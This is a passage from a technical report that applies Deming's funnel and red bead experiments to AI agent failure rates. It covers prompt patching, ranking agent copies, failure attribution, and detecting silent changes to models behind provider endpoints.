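| 9 | −2 | −4 | 12 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | −11 | 5 |
| 11 | −1 | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 2 | 3 | −8 | 6 |
| 13 | −2 | −4 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 6 |

The swings under rule 3 happen to shrink in this stretch, but only by luck.

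People do follow Rule 4, foolish as it looks. Olsen gives the example of an operator who matches the colour of each item to the one before. A team that tunes each new grader to agree with the previous one does much the same, because every small mismatch carries over to the next grader. Tuning every grader against the same human-labelled transcripts avoids the problem.

### Correcting only part of each miss

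Some agent settings do work like a funnel. Suppose the agent hands a task to a person when its confidence is below a threshold, and each notch on the threshold changes the expected number of failures by one a day. The team wants to stay near 16, because a stricter threshold would send people too much work. If it had corrected the threshold by the full miss every evening, the ten daily counts at the start of this report would have been

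14, 21, 13, 11, 22, 21, 9, 14, 21, 13

instead of 14, 19, 16, 11, 17, 22, 15, 13, 18, 15. The average squared distance from 16 rises from 9.0 to 21.1.

A more cautious team might correct only a fraction λ of each miss. The funnel's next position is then (1 − λ)*f*ₖ − λ*e*ₖ. Once its variance has settled, it must satisfy

variance of position = (1 − λ)² × variance of position + λ²σ²

which gives λσ² ÷ (2 − λ). Adding the new drop's own σ² gives

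variance of the miss = 2σ² ÷ (2 − λ)

On a stable process, correcting a fifth of each miss adds 11% to the variance, correcting half adds 33%, and correcting all of it adds 100%. Small corrections do little harm, but leaving the setting alone is better than any correction.

### Why a patch seems to work

Suppose the agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date. An engineer adds an instruction to check dates against the order record, reruns the task and sees it pass. If every run has an 8% chance of failing, the agent had a 92% chance of passing that retry even with the old prompt.

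That figure is an upper limit, because a task that has just failed is more likely than average to be a hard one. If tasks have different failure probabilities *p*, then

chance that the retry fails = average of *p*² ÷ average of *p*

With the earlier mix of 80% easy tasks that fail 5% of the time and 20% hard tasks that fail 20% of the time, an unchanged agent that retries a failed task passes 87.5% of the time. On the fixed test set, where 9 tasks always fail and 14 fail half the time, it passes only 22% of the time. The engineer can find out which situation applies by running the failed task ten times with the old prompt. If the agent passes nine times, a pass with the new prompt is almost no evidence that the change helped. If it fails all ten, a few passes with the new prompt are evidence that the change helped, though only for that task.

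Whole days can mislead a team in the same way. An unusually bad day is partly due to chance, so the next day is usually better. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. After a day with 22 failures, an unchanged agent has fewer than 22 the next day about eleven times in twelve. Even if the engineer's patch raised the true failure rate from 8% to 10%, the next day would look better about two times in three.

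Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, tested whether edits fix the failures that prompt them. The data came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one model reads the log of a failed task and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent that never sees the failure then rewrites the agent's code. Because the system chose each failure at random, the agent's other failures serve as a comparison. Across 145 edits, the new version solved the task that prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and the agent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The difference is within chance and gives no sign that the edits targeted the failures that prompted them. The system's instructions asked for general improvements, and the models it used are now old, so an engineer with a good diagnosis could do better. But a team that looked only at the solved tasks would have credited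 the edits with all of them.

### What else the patch changes

The running example has 184 good runs a day and only 16 bad ones, so a patch has far more to break than to fix. If it repairs a share *r* of the failures and breaks a share *b* of the good runs, the daily count changes by

184*b* − 16*r*

If an agent fails 8% of its runs, a patch that fixes half of those failures but breaks 4.3% of the runs that used to pass leaves the error rate at about 8%. Rerunning only the failed tasks won't reveal the new failures.

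Rong He measured how often prompt revisions fix wrong answers and break right ones in a controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With three lines of instructions, the model answered 79.4% of 180 reasoning questions correctly. In each revision attempt, it was given one question it had failed, along with the correct answer, and rewrote the original instructions. The 27 attempts that produced usable instructions fixed the question that prompted the revision 52% of the time. But on average, the revisions fixed 28% of the 37 wrong answers and broke 31% of the 143 right ones, lowering the score by 19 points. Only 4 of the 27 beat the original.

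About half of that loss came from answers that were in the wrong format or cut off by a length limit. More lenient scoring reduced the loss to 9.8 points. Many revisions rewrote a line that controlled the length and format of every answer, and these lost 26 points on average, compared with 4.9 for revisions that kept the line. In a second study, the software supplied the format instructions and the model could not edit them. Revisions of sound instructions then lowered accuracy on new questions by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The worst damage therefore seems avoidable, but even without it the revisions did not improve accuracy on average.

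An instruction can also help with one kind of task and hurt another. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added the same generic rules to prompts for several kinds of task, with 30 test cases for each. With Qwen 2.5, another small model, passes rose from 4 to 22 on extracting data in a strict format but fell from 26 to 9 on answering questions with citations. Each case ran only once, but chance is very unlikely to explain changes that large. It could easily explain some smaller changes, such as a fall from 19 to 16 for Llama 3 with rules written to avoid conflicts.

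A revised prompt can fix many answers and break as many others, leaving the total unchanged. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models and counted the answers that changed. On 49 questions about hearsay law, one revised prompt fixed 8 answers and broke 9. On 42 instruction-following tasks, another fixed 12 and broke 2. A quick test is to divide the net change by the square root of the number of changed answers. If the two prompts are equally good, this ratio has a standard deviation of about 1. It is −0.2 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Some answers would have changed on a rerun with the same prompt, so the revision did not cause all 17 changes in the first case.

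### Prompts that only grow

A single patch may be harmless, but patches accumulate. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes teams adding instructions such as "be polite" and "do not promise refunds" until nobody can safely edit the prompt. According to *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), the instruction files that coding agents read gain lines and rarely lose them, because later editors can't work out why a line is there. When the prompts included comments giving the reason for each instruction, excess growth over 51 steps fell from 211% to 1.4%.

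Long lists of rules are hard to follow in full. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules at once about matters such as word counts and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced a single response that obeyed them all. This can happen even when a model follows each rule reliably. If it follows each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it obeys all 80 in only 1.7% of responses. In production, many rules don't apply to a given request, but a team with 80 rules should still expect the agent to break some of them, and each new patch adds another rule it can break.

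A model used as a grader may miss failures to follow instructions. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment with up to ten simultaneous instructions. With all ten, a model grader reported full compliance in 65.7% of cases, while a program that checked the same requirement found it in 21.3%.

Adding an instruction can also make agents worse at their main job, even when they follow it. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a prompt against needlessly long code cut verbosity by 28% to 36% on three OpenAI models. It also lowered the strictest measure of working code by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the models tested. *SWE-IF* (2025) asked models to revise code under five added instructions unrelated to what the code did. On one of its benchmarks, all but two models lost more than 5% of their functional performance. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that instruction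 files for coding agents did not generally raise success rates but increased running costs by more than 20%.

Teams keep patching prompts partly because it is cheap. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) notes that trying a new wording costs almost nothing and gives an answer in seconds, while a proper test costs money every time it runs.

### Where the analogy fails

None of this evidence shows that prompt patching follows the funnel's algebra. A failed run has no distance or direction from a target, an added sentence doesn't move the agent by a measured amount, and no theorem establishes that patching doubles the variance of an error rate. The harm also differs, because Rule 2 increases only the scatter and leaves the average miss at zero, whereas a bad patch can raise the average failure rate and keep it there.

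Some patches also remove a real defect permanently, which moving the funnel cannot do. Rong He planted wrong rules in the small model's instructions, such as one to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. Edits prompted by a single failure then raised the score by 5.4 points on average, and 21 of 28 beat the faulty original. In another test, an agent used a small library of code to look up shop orders. Accuracy on new questions rose by 11.2 points on average when the editor had a failure to work from and changed only the part at fault. The editor was told which part that was, but a real team would have to find it.

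If one failure leads the team to discover that the prompt gives the wrong refund period, the team should correct it that day, because the error affects every refund request and the evidence is in the prompt itself. Waiting makes sense when the transcript shows only that the agent made a mistake, and the proposed fix is to tell the agent not to make it again.

### When regular adjustment is right

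The funnel results also depend on the process not drifting. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that active control can increase variance, but argued that this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, which had used active control with excellent results for decades. In a chemical plant, for example, the raw material may change gradually, and the product will stay off target until someone compensates.

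Suppose the agent's expected failure count drifts by a random step each day, with variance ω². If the team corrects a fraction λ of each miss with the threshold, the variance settles at

2σ² ÷ (2 − λ) + ω² ÷ (λ(2 − λ))

The first part comes from reacting to noise, as before. The second comes from drift that the team hasn't yet corrected, and it shrinks as λ rises towards 1. The table uses a step variance of 0.05σ², which means a typical step of just under one failure a day.

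| Share of each miss corrected | Variance, stable agent | Variance, drifting agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | σ² | 1.5σ² after 10 days, 2.5σ² after 30, and still growing |
| 20% | 1.11σ² | 1.25σ² |
| 50% | 1.33σ² | 1.40σ² |
| 100% | 2σ² | 2.05σ² |

For this drifting agent, correcting 20% of each miss is the best possible choice, and doing nothing soon becomes the worst.

To tell which case it is in, a team can leave the settings alone for a while and compare results from neighbouring days. A stable agent's results are uncorrelated from one day to the next, while a drifting agent's are positively correlated. If the team is already overcorrecting, high and low days will tend to alternate, and under rule 2 the correlation is −0.5. Slow drift takes longer to detect. For the agent in the table, the correlation over 25 days would be about 0.15, which is less than its standard error of 0.2. Over 100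 days it would be about 0.4, with a standard error of 0.1. A cumulative sum chart can also reveal slow drift.

Regular adjustment also requires the team to know what effect a change will have. It may know this for a confidence threshold, but not for a new sentence in the prompt. If the team knows what is drifting, it can often correct that directly. For example, an agent that quotes prices from a list will make more errors as the list ages, and updating the list every Monday fixes this without anyone reacting to individual failures.

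### How to improve a stable agent

Lowering a stable failure rate means changing the system on the evidence of many failures.

1. **Group the failures.** A month of the running example produces about 480. The team sorts a random sample of them by cause and looks for a large group that one change could remove. Suppose a quarter of them are wrong dates, because the prompt never says which time zone to use.
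2. **Propose one change.** If the team makes five at once, it won't know which ones helped. Deleting an old instruction counts as a change too. The team records the reason for the change next to the instruction.
3. **Test it against the old version on the same tasks.** The tasks should include plenty that used to pass, and some failures that nobody looked at while writing the change.
4. **Adopt it or drop it, by a rule chosen beforehand.** If the test shows no benefit, the old prompt stays.

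If the time-zone instruction removes all of the date errors and breaks nothing, the failure rate falls from 8% to 6%. In live traffic, the team needs about 2,550 runs of each version, or 26 days with the traffic split in half, to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the 5% significance level. The fixed test set described above needs only about four repeats per version, or 800 runs each, but those repeats show only whether the change helps on these 200 tasks. If the team can do more runs, new tasks are usually more useful than further repeats.

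Testing several candidates and keeping the best brings back regression to the mean. If five equally good prompts are each run four times on that test set, the winner will seem to have about 1.1 fewer failures per 200 tasks than the average of the five. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, the chosen prompts gained 7.9 points on the questions used to develop and select them, but 5.2 on new ones. The winner therefore needs a second test on fresh tasks. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes such a test, in which a prompt chosen using 24 tasks scored 0.079 higher than the original on a composite measure across 500 other tasks. The last two candidates were longer still, and both did worse in the selection stage.

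Records from the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest how much it matters which edits are kept. In its main run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 software tasks and broke about 6. The system kept an archive of agents and favoured the better ones as starting points, and its best score rose from 20% to 50%. In another run, every working edit replaced the previous version, whether or not it was better, and the score never exceeded 23.3% in 80 rounds. Rong He simulated both runs with edits whose average effect was zero and got similar results, so selection alone could account for the difference. A team that keeps every patch is using the second run's method, though there was only one run of each kind.

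Sometimes no candidate prompt beats the old one. *p1* (2026) separates the variation in scores into differences between prompts and randomness in the responses, and finds that searching for a better prompt fails when randomness dominates. In *RLPE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 improved a weaker model's prompts by 4.4 and 4.2 points, but models gained little from revising their own prompts. A team whose candidates all score within the noise should work on the tools, the model or the range of tasks the agent accepts instead of rewording the prompt.

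## When the chart shows no signal: why single runs should not be ranked or blamed

Even a team that leaves a stable agent's prompt alone can misread its results by ranking them. It might call one prompt the best of six after a single round of tests, or retire whichever sub-agent (an agent that handles part of a larger job) had the most failures. Deming used a box of beads to show managers the problem with such rankings.

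### The red bead experiment

Six volunteers play workers whose job is to make white beads. Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, describes the equipment as a box of 4,000 beads, 800 of them red, and a paddle with 50 hollows. Each worker mixes the beads, dips the paddle and takes it to inspectors, who count the red beads as defects. The beads then go back in the box. Each worker does this four times, once per "day".

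Deming played the foreman and blamed the workers for the red beads. Neave (2021), who has run the experiment about 150 times with the same equipment, describes the role in *The Experiment on Red Beads*. The foreman sets a quota of five red beads, praises workers with low counts, criticizes the technique of those with high counts, and eventually fires the three workers with the most red beads.

If each of the 50 beads in the paddle has a 20% chance of being red, the expected count is 50 × 0.2 = 10, and the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2.8. The control limits, three standard deviations either side of the expected count, are 1.5 and 18.5, so any count from 2 to 18 is ordinary. A worker meets the quota only by luck, about once in 20 draws.

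Martin gives the results of a seminar that Deming held in Massachusetts on 6 February 1985:

| Worker | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 43 |
| Pat | 17 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 35 |
| Bob | 11 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 31 |
| Steve | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 31 |
| Horst | 12 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 43 |
| Dave | 9 | 11 | 7 | 10 | 37 |

All 24 counts are inside the limits of 1.0 and 17.4, calculated from their average, so the chart shows no signal of a real change. Pat had the worst count on the first day and the best on the second. The total for all six workers fell from 71 on the first day to 48 on the last, and a foreman could easily credit that drop to his own firmness. The workers' highest and lowest four-day totals differ by 12, while chance alone would separate six such totals by about 14 on average, so the results don't suggest that Bob was better at the job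 than Dick.

The Deming Institute says one lesson of the red bead experiment is that it's a fallacy to rank people for next year by their past performance. Hunter, in *Lessons From the Red Bead Experiment with Dr. Deming*, quotes Deming as saying that perhaps 98% of performance comes from the system, and Martin cites 94% from one of Deming's books. Both figures were Deming's judgements. The experiment can't support either one, because its workers have no influence at all over their results.

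Deming (1992) points out in *The Little Blue Book*, a collection of quotations, that if 20 people do a job, two will always be in the bottom tenth. He did not claim that everybody is equal, but he thought the useful question was who is "statistically out of line and in need of help".

### Why the average need not be ten

Deming told his audiences not to assume, as they usually did, that a box with 20% red beads must give an average of ten red beads per draw in the long run. According to Martin, the four paddles Deming used over the decades had long-run averages of 11.3, 9.6, 9.2 and 9.4.

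Dipping a paddle is not the same as drawing beads with random numbers, because the beads and the paddle's hollows differ slightly. Deming said his red beads were heavier than the white ones. Lean Blog's *Has the Lean Movement Failed to Learn from Dr. Deming’s Mistake?* (2017) describes weighing another kit, in which the red beads were lighter. Ten grams took 136 red beads or 92 white ones.

The limits should therefore come from the observed counts rather than the share of red beads in the box. Edwards (1998) shows in *Deming’s red bead experiment and mechanical sampling* that the share of red beads in the paddle is an unbiased estimate of the process's defect rate, whatever the box contains. Similarly, a model's published failure rate on a benchmark doesn't determine its failure rate in a particular harness.

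The paddles also show that a few results can fail to reveal a real difference. A worker in the experiment makes four draws, but it would take about 36 with each paddle to have an 80% chance of telling the 11.3 paddle from the 9.4 one at the 5% significance level.

### Six identical agents

Now suppose a team runs six copies of the running agent, with the same model, prompt and tools, and gives each one 50 tasks drawn at random from the same traffic. Every copy has an 8% chance of failing on each task, so it averages 4 failures with a sigma of 1.9. Two rounds might look like this (invented, but typical):

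| Copy | Failures, first round | Failures, second round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 6 |
| E | 7 | 4 |
| F | 3 | 2 |

After the first round, E seems to fail on 14% of its tasks and B on 4%. Gaps of this size are normal even among identical agents. Under the binomial formula, the best of six identical copies averages 1.8 failures in 50 tasks and the worst averages 6.5. The best and worst differ by at least four failures, or eight percentage points, in about 77% of rounds.

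Deming's question gives a better rule than a ranking. With 50 tasks, a copy counts as an outlier only if it fails ten or more. Among six identical copies, at least one fails that many in about 3% of rounds, whereas a ranking puts one of them last every time.

The rule misses real faults. It would flag a doubled failure rate only 27% of the time, as would the earlier chart with 50 tasks a day. The faulty copy would, however, finish alone in last place in about 65% of rounds. Last place is therefore weak evidence of a fault and a reason to give that copy more tasks.

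Running more tasks doesn't help if the copies receive different work. Martin lists two faulty assumptions behind ranking people: that workers control their own results, and that the system affects everyone equally. If the software that assigns tasks sends E more of the hard ones, a longer trial will only rank E last more reliably. To compare copies, a team has to assign tasks at random or give every copy the same ones.

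### The winner's second round

If the six candidates are identical, the winner loses its lead in the next round, when its failures rise on average from 1.8 back to 4. The copy seemed to fail on 3.5% of tasks, but its real failure rate is 8%. The same applies to random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random draws. A seed that produced good answers on one set of tasks is no more likely than any other seed to do so on another set.

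Neave's red bead experiment at a company in Ireland shows the effect on a small scale. After three rounds, he kept the three workers with the fewest red beads, who had averaged 8.8 per draw, and fired three who had averaged 10.7. The remaining workers then did double shifts and averaged 10.0 over six draws. Six draws are too few to prove anything alone, but since the workers were drawing at random from the same box, there was no reason to expect them to stay at 8.8.

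Six different prompts may really differ. If their true failure rates have a standard deviation of *τ*, and *s* is the standard deviation due to sampling, then with roughly normal rates

share of the winner's lead that remains = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *s*²)

Suppose the true error rates of the six prompts vary around 8% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The table shows the winner's average lead over the mean of all six, first in the round it won and then in a new round.

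| Tasks per prompt | Lead when it wins | Lead in a new round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 2.3 points |

With 50 tasks each, almost four-fifths of the winner's 5.5-point lead is luck. Choosing the winner is still reasonable if all six prompts cost the same to run. The truly best prompt would lead by about 2.5 points on average, and choosing the winner of even this small test captures nearly half of that gain. But it would be a mistake to report the 5.5 points as an improvement, or to pay for a more expensive prompt because of them. The team should estimate the winner's failure rate using only a fresh round of testing.

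The luckiest candidate looks more impressive when there are more candidates. Across Neave's 150 or so runs, the lowest total was 203 red beads and the highest was 270, roughly the gap that chance would produce. The group that got 203 consisted of five department heads from the British government's statistical office and a professor of statistics. The group that got 270 was the first of two in Madrid, and the second got 227. Neave uses these results to show how easily someone can find data to support a prejudice.

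### Beads have no transcripts

The red bead experiment is a poor model of an agent in one important respect, because an agent leaves a transcript that can show how an error happened. Looking at a red bead does not explain how it got into the paddle. If the transcript shows the agent reading 03/04 as 3 April when the customer meant 4 March, and the prompt has no rule about date order, that one failure is enough to find the defect and fix it.

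This objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how reliably someone can find the cause of a failure in a single transcript. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested how well language models can name the agent responsible for a failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. In the three methods it tried, a model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it flagged a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake.

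The accompanying benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failed runs by groups of agents, some built by hand and some by an algorithm. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original accuracies for naming the right step as 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. Naming the right agent is easier. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read whole logs from the hand-built systems, which averaged 5.7 agents per run, and named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. The agent's name might be enough for a team that wants to assign blame, but an engineer needs to know the step to fix the fault.

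GPT-4o dates from 2024, and better results than these are possible. *Structural Baselines Matter* reports that a small model trained to trace errors did better on Who&When than larger general ones. It also warns that the position of the labelled step can distort the scores, so it measures accuracy as the gain over a method that uses position alone. Requiring the exact step can also be too strict. *DeFA* (2026) and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also count answers within a few steps of the labelled one, which is often close enough for an engineer who will read that part of the log anyway.

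A better model would not remove every difficulty, because some failures have no single cause and others are not caused by the agent. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 148 agent transcripts in which people marked 841 errors, or nearly six per transcript. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failed runs on a tool-use benchmark because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. At that rate, something other than the agent would cause about two of the example agent's 16 daily failures, and a judge that must always blame an agent would get both wrong.

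### Testing an explanation

One way to be sure why a run failed is to introduce the error deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted a controlled error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They did this for 12,326 runs, so they knew which step to label in each. Even so, *DeFA* notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

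A team can test an explanation for a failed run by restoring the state just before the suspected step and letting the agent continue ten times with the step corrected and ten times without the correction. If nine corrected runs succeed and only one uncorrected run does, the explanation is probably right. If eight uncorrected runs succeed, the step explains little, however bad it looks in the transcript. One successful corrected run is not enough evidence, because an unchanged agent often passes on a retry.

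Without such a test, people easily accept the first plausible story. Neave was nervous before his first turn as foreman about having to comment on 24 practically random numbers, but he soon found that he could give a reason for any of them. An engineer who reads E's seven failed transcripts will also find faults, and will probably attribute them to E. Reading B's two failed transcripts as well would help show whether those faults are particular to E.

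### The fault belongs to all six copies

Suppose the date error was in one of E's transcripts. All six copies have the same prompt, so all six have the defect. If ambiguous dates turn up in 2% of tasks and always cause a failure, each copy has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting none in 50 tasks. About two of the six copies would therefore make no date errors, and B might be one of them. Replacing E with B would not fix the defect, but correcting the prompt would remove it from every copy.

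A commenter on Lean Blog recalls a Japanese instructor who was unimpressed by the red bead experiment and asked why anyone had allowed red beads into the box. The transcript can help the team answer that question because it contains evidence of how the agent fails, which the team can check against the prompt or by rerunning the step. Finding out whether E fails more often than its equals requires comparing rates over many runs, so the transcript can't support that claim.

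Sometimes a transcript does show that a copy differs from the others. E's memory might contain an old price list, or its password might have expired. Either would be equally good evidence of a difference if E had come first in the round. Like Deming's paddles, copies that are supposed to be identical may not be, so the team should compare E's settings, tools and stored memory with those of the other five before explaining its seven failures.

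## Signals from outside: when the provider changes the model or its serving

Copies of an agent that share a prompt usually share a model too, and most teams rent that model from a provider. If the provider changes the model, every copy changes at once, and the team's own records don't show why.

### What can change behind a model's name

An agent sends its requests to an endpoint, the internet address where a provider or hosting company runs a named model. As Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out, an endpoint can pass every check of speed and availability while its answers drift. Without changing the name, the company can change:

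- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training
- the quantisation, which stores those numbers less precisely to save memory and money
- the routing, which decides which servers handle a request
- the serving software and the chips it runs on
- default settings, such as a hidden system prompt or a cap on how long the model reasons
- safety filters that block requests or answers

A change may affect only some of a model's users. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version's scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times. The paper attributes the shift to an unannounced configuration change on the website, which fits the results, but xAI published nothing to confirm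 it.

### What pinning a version guarantees

A model alias points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, while a snapshot name refers to one fixed version. Pinning a model means calling it by its snapshot name.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers and seven hosting companies. All nine providers offered model names with a version or date, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin. Two published which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so an agent that called it would have changed models repeatedly without any edit to its own code.

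Pinning prevents that, but the filters, serving software and hardware can still change. An API's reply names the model version, but Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify it. The same snapshot can also behave differently at another company. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision at which it runs each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can confirm that the deployed model hasn't changed.

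A pinned version also doesn't last. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, for example.

Pinning is still worth doing because it lets the team choose when to upgrade and mark the date on the chart. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) also propose tests for each kind of risk and a gate that blocks a new version until it passes them. The gate works for upgrades the team controls, but when the provider changes something behind a pinned name, the team can only run the tests afterwards.

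### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence of changing models, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version was right 84.0% of the time when asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and the June version 51.1%. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran exactly as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. OpenAI offered the two versions as separately dated snapshots, so these were not silent updates.

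*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of an early version of the paper, argued that the model's behaviour had changed but not its ability. The June model added explanatory text around its code, which stopped the answer from running, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct. The early version of the paper had also tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried composite (non-prime) numbers, they found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite".

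The later version of the paper included 500 composite numbers and still found the large drop. But about two-thirds of the composites in its range are even or end in 5, which makes them easy to recognise. The critics had excluded numbers with small factors. The March version of the model got about 70% of the composites right, roughly what it would score by recognising only the easy ones. This supports the critics but doesn't prove them right.

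The distinction between extra text and a lost ability matters less at first to a team with a control chart. If the team's harness runs the model's code as it arrives, the extra text causes real failures, as noted in the critique. The distinction matters more when the team fixes the problem, because a few lines of software can strip out extra text but cannot restore a lost ability.

### Watching the model's probabilities

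Repeating a benchmark often enough to catch silent changes is expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that uses log probabilities, which some endpoints return on request. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens.

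1. Every hour, the monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. For each token, it averages the log probability over the latest 24 replies and over the 24 before those.
3. It takes the difference between the two averages, ignores the sign, and averages the differences over all the tokens.

If *āᵢ* and *b̄ᵢ* are the two averages for token *i*, and there are *n* tokens, the result is

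*S* = (1 ÷ *n*) Σ |*āᵢ* − *b̄ᵢ*|

The log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so *S* is never exactly zero. A single letter is enough because retraining or quantising a model usually changes all its weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts.

The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They measured how often comparing an altered copy with the original showed a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. By chance, this would happen 50% of the time.

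| Method | Correct ordering | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Comparing longer texts | 67.0% | $146 |

They then checked 189 endpoints of ten providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them to open-weight models. Some endpoints were observed for only part of that period, so the total observation time was 42.8 endpoint-years, or about one suspected change per endpoint every 14 months. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years. OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, compared with about six expected at the average rate.

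No provider confirmed any of these changes. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Leshin and colleagues, who monitor endpoints by comparing samples of text, did get one confirmation, from a host called Parasail. Their system flagged a change there in December 2025, and Parasail told them it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

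The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. These made up 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers.

### Why the alarm sat at twelve standard deviations

Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also greater than 1.0. Three-sigma limits would have produced too many false signals to pick out the real changes. The study checked 189 endpoints hourly over four months, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 checks. If 0.27% of those checks fell outside the limits by chance, there would be about 1,000 false signals even if no provider changed anything, or about 500 if only increases counted.

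If *S* were normally distributed, a limit of about 4.5 sigma would have been enough to expect only one false signal in the whole study. But *S* is skewed because it is an average of absolute differences. The standard deviation also came from only the latest 100 hourly values, about four days of data, and successive values share almost all their data, so the estimate can easily be much too small. The researchers had no record of true changes to check the rule against, so twelve sigma was a cautious judgement and its real false-signal rate is unknown.

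A value of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. In the laboratory, the method could often detect a single step of further training, but the more cautious field rule would probably have missed many changes that small. Like other moving limits, the field rule would also miss a gradual change.

A company with many agents has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it has twenty agents like the one in the running example, each with its own daily chart. With the upper limit at 28 failures, the charts together give about 20 false signals a year. To reduce that to one a year, the company would have to raise every limit to 32 failures, and the average time to detect a rise in the failure rate from 8% to 12% would grow from 4.6 days to 18.

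The company can do better by looking at the charts together. If the agents are independent and unchanged, two charts will signal on the same day only about once in two years. Two signals on one day are therefore good evidence of a shared cause, such as a change to the model all the agents use, and the company can keep the limits at 28.

### Prompts on which the model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) describes B3IT, a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses "border inputs", the paper's term for prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied.

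At temperature 0, a small change to a model's weights won't replace a token that is far more probable than the alternatives. When two tokens are tied, the rounding differences described earlier determine which one is chosen, so repeated requests return a mixture of both. Even a tiny change to the model can then make one token clearly more probable, so that repeated requests all return that token.

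B3IT finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check takes three new answers per prompt, or 15 requests. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the nearest earlier method that also uses only text. B3IT found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

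The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. To guard against noise in a single check, they counted a change only if the answers stayed near the reference for at least four days and then away from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met that rule. Together AI's public changelog explains one of these changes. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who had requested the original version would not have known without reading the changelog.

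### Three faults at Anthropic

The best-documented change in serving was accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September of that year.

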